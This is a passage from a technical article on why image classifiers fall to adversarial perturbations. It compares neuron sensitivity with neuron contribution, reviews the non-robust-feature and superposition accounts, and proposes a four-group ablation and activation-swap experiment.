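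The choice of rows mattered, because random rows from the same layers did much worse. For hate, the refusal rate was 81% with the rows relevance propagation chose and 27% with random ones. Many different sets of rows can thus be sufficient for a behaviour without any of them being necessary. Eswar and colleagues state that they did not test necessity, and that a method's top rows should not be read as *the* mechanism.

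Sensitive neurons that don't affect any class can also hide a shared mechanism. If a layer had 20 such neurons, like neuron 6, their large activation changes could make them fill the whole sensitive set. The overlap with the top contributors would then be zero, even if those contributors were the next 20 most sensitive neurons and accounted for the entire change in the margin.

The overlap between the two sets also depends on which layers each ranking covers. A filter in an early layer may change a lot under attack and pass the change on to the penultimate neurons that produce the wrong answer. If an analyst ranks sensitivity over the whole network but contribution only in the penultimate layer, that filter can't be in both sets, even though it helps cause the wrong answer.

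Low overlap would be stronger evidence for separate mechanisms if it persisted at larger $k$, after grouping neurons that carry nearly the same signal, and after dropping neurons that have no effect on the margin.

### Predictions from rival accounts of adversarial examples

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that attacks exploit non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. In one experiment, they perturbed each training image so that a network would assign it a randomly chosen class, labelled it with that class, and trained a new network on the relabelled images. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network did well on ordinary test images.

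Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The new network reached 62.0% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, so the perturbations must contain real evidence for the target classes.

Ilyas and colleagues treat the penultimate activations as the features a classifier uses. On their account, the neurons that a targeted attack activates should be among those that contribute to the target class on clean images of that class. The two sets shouldn't match completely, because neurons for robust features contribute a lot but their activations barely change under attack. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), however, argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. If single neurons respond to both, there may be few strong contributors whose activations barely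 change.

Some attacks don't use such features. Ilyas and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, and Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common these attacks are. They attacked one network and checked whether the perturbation also changed the average output of four others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If the average output barely changed, they classed the attack as an "adversarial bug", a blind spot of one network. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that changed the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between clean images of the two classes.

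| Attack strength | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3 | not reported |
| 3 | 39.6 | not reported |
| 5 | 14.5 | 42.8 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 36.6 |
| 16 | not reported | 24.5 |
| 32 | not reported | 3.5 |

Zhang and colleagues used a default strength of 8, so the overlap they found in ordinary networks probably applies to attacks that use real features. The same comparison in an adversarially trained network would mix both kinds of attack. Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum, so the cut-off of a tenth was chosen for convenience.

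A bug can raise the target class's margin only by moving penultimate-layer neurons with suitable margin weights. Contribution measured on attacked images would therefore overlap with sensitivity whether the attack uses bugs or features. The two accounts make different predictions for clean images of the target class. An attack that uses truck features should activate the neurons that real trucks activate, while a bug could reach the same margin through an unusual combination of neurons. If so, the overlap between sensitive neurons and those that contribute to the target class on clean images should rise with attack strength in an ordinary network, as attacks rely less on bugs and more on features. The linear approximation predicts no such rise, though neurons switching on at higher strengths could also cause one.

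The other main rival explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then partly activates others, an effect called interference. Interference is usually small on natural images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can add up many small effects.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. Their paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, is an updated version of the one whose linear model appears above. In one attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car", the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". To see whether such side effects are systematic, they used the readout weights to predict how each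 attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two neurons for all ten classes and 0.16 with ten neurons.

Strong weight decay can have the same effect as a narrow layer, so interference between classes could still matter in VGG-16, even though its 512 penultimate neurons are more than enough for ten classes. In a transformer with 384 neurons, increasing the weight decay twentyfold reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variation in activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

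In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used sparse autoencoders to count active features in ResNet-18. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average, and PGD-attacked images activated 351. Even if every feature from the clean image stayed active, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of active features would be about 0.36. A weaker one-step attack activated 128, so an attack doesn't necessarily switch on hundreds of new features.

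If attacks work through interference, they should move many neurons slightly, including ones that mainly serve other classes. The neurons most sensitive to perturbation should then lie partly outside the target class's top contributors, especially in narrow layers. But a large overlap wouldn't refute this account, because a neuron that takes part in many features can rank high on both measures for unrelated reasons. Evidence that the attack also changes the scores of other classes would support it better.

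Researchers have not settled how much interference matters in ordinary networks. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts on a small linear network with enough dimensions for every class, but they describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of vulnerability. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reaches a similar conclusion and cites conflicting evidence on adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure, which suggests that such training reduces superposition, whereas Bereska and colleagues found that the effective number of features can increase.

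### A four-group experiment

Interventions could distinguish between these possibilities much better than another measurement of overlap could. We would choose an original class and a target class, and rank the neurons of one layer by their absolute contribution to the margin on clean images of both classes. Using different images, we would then rank the same neurons by their sensitivity to attacks from the original class to the target. The two top-$k$ sets divide the layer into four groups: neurons in both sets, only in the contribution set, only in the sensitivity set, and in neither.

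Testing the same number of neurons from each group prevents the largest group from showing the largest effect just because it has more neurons. Each group also needs a control group of neurons from the same layer that have similar clean activations and belong to neither set. If the most active neurons are all in one set or the other, no good match exists and $k$ is too large.

The experiment has two parts. Ablation on clean images shows what the correct decision depends on. We would fix neurons at their mean output, as Ghorbani and Zou did, because setting them to zero changes the average signal that later layers receive. The other part swaps activations between runs. We run the network on the attacked image but give one group of neurons the activations it had on the clean image. If $m$ is the margin of the original class over the target, the share of the damage that this repairs is

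$$R=\frac{m_{\text{swap}}-m_{\text{attacked}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{attacked}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the swap did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the margin.

In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu made such swaps one filter at a time in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Across 256 ImageNet images, the best filter for each image restored about 0.2 of the difference on average. In the example they plot, the average filter restored 0.002. Taking the largest of thousands of values for each image exaggerates the effect somewhat, but that doesn't fully explain a hundredfold gap.

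The best filter varied widely, with 184 different ones across the 256 images. There were 54 when one clean image was paired with 256 different targets, and 87 when one target was paired with 256 clean images. The groups should therefore be specific to a pair of classes. Nearly all the best filters were in late layers, but this doesn't rule out the early ones, since an early disturbance may be spread over too many filters for swapping any single one to repair it.

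In the six-neuron example, the experiment uses the top three neurons on each score. For simplicity, we compute contribution from the one clean image and ablate neurons by setting their activations to zero. The clean margin of A over B is 3.66.

| Group | Neurons | Clean margin after ablation | Share repaired by the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 3.88 | 0.23 |
| Contribution only | 1, 2 | −0.39 | 0.27 |
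| Sensitivity only | 5, 6 | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 3 | 3.66 | 0 |

The correct decision depends on neurons 1 and 2, while neuron 5 accounts for half of the damage and the rest of the sensitivity-only group for none. Neuron 5 also has the largest readout weight to B and would probably be a top contributor on clean images of class B, so the damage may not take a separate route. Without clean images of the target class, an ordinary evidence neuron can look like a special weakness, so the full experiment needs both classes.

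The swap should also be done in the other direction, inserting attacked activations into the clean run, because comparing the two directions reveals redundancy. Take the saturated pair, whose output is $\min(h_1+h_2,\,1)$, and suppose an attack lowers both activations from 1 to 0. Restoring either neuron returns the output to 1, but inserting either neuron's attacked value into the clean run changes nothing. If the output were $\max(h_1+h_2-1,\,0)$ instead, it would need both neurons, so restoring one would leave the output at 0, and inserting one attacked value into the clean run would lower it from 1 to 0.

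The next table gives the result that each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | Ablation on clean images | Swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbations act through the neurons that normally carry class evidence | The "both" group costs much more accuracy than its control | Restoring "both" repairs most of the margin, and "sensitivity only" repairs little |
| Perturbations use a separate route | "Contribution only" costs the most, and "sensitivity only" costs little | Restoring "sensitivity only" repairs most of the margin |
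| The overlap comes from activation scale | Each group costs about as much as its control | Each group repairs about as much as its control |
| Redundant neurons carry the same evidence | Each group costs little alone, but together they cost a lot | Restoring one group repairs much, and corrupting one does little |
| Many small interference effects add up | No group stands out | The repair is spread over all four groups, and scores for unrelated classes also return to normal |

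Real results would probably be mixed, and the redundancy pattern could appear together with any of the others. It would help to attack the network again from scratch after each ablation. If new attacks succeed through other neurons, the ablated group wasn't necessary, however much swapping it had repaired. Analyzing bugs separately would also help. Crawford and colleagues found that random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes restored the correct prediction for 86% of images under attacks that fool only one network, but for fewer than 5% under ordinary PGD. Repeating the predictions with such changes would roughly separate bugs from other attacks without training more networks.

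In the penultimate layer, most of this can be calculated without intervention. A group's share of the repair is the sum of margin weight times activation change over its neurons, divided by the same sum over the whole layer. Anyone with Zhang and colleagues' trained networks and attacked images could calculate it. The swaps are worth running in earlier layers, where the shares needn't add up to 1 and the weights alone don't determine them.
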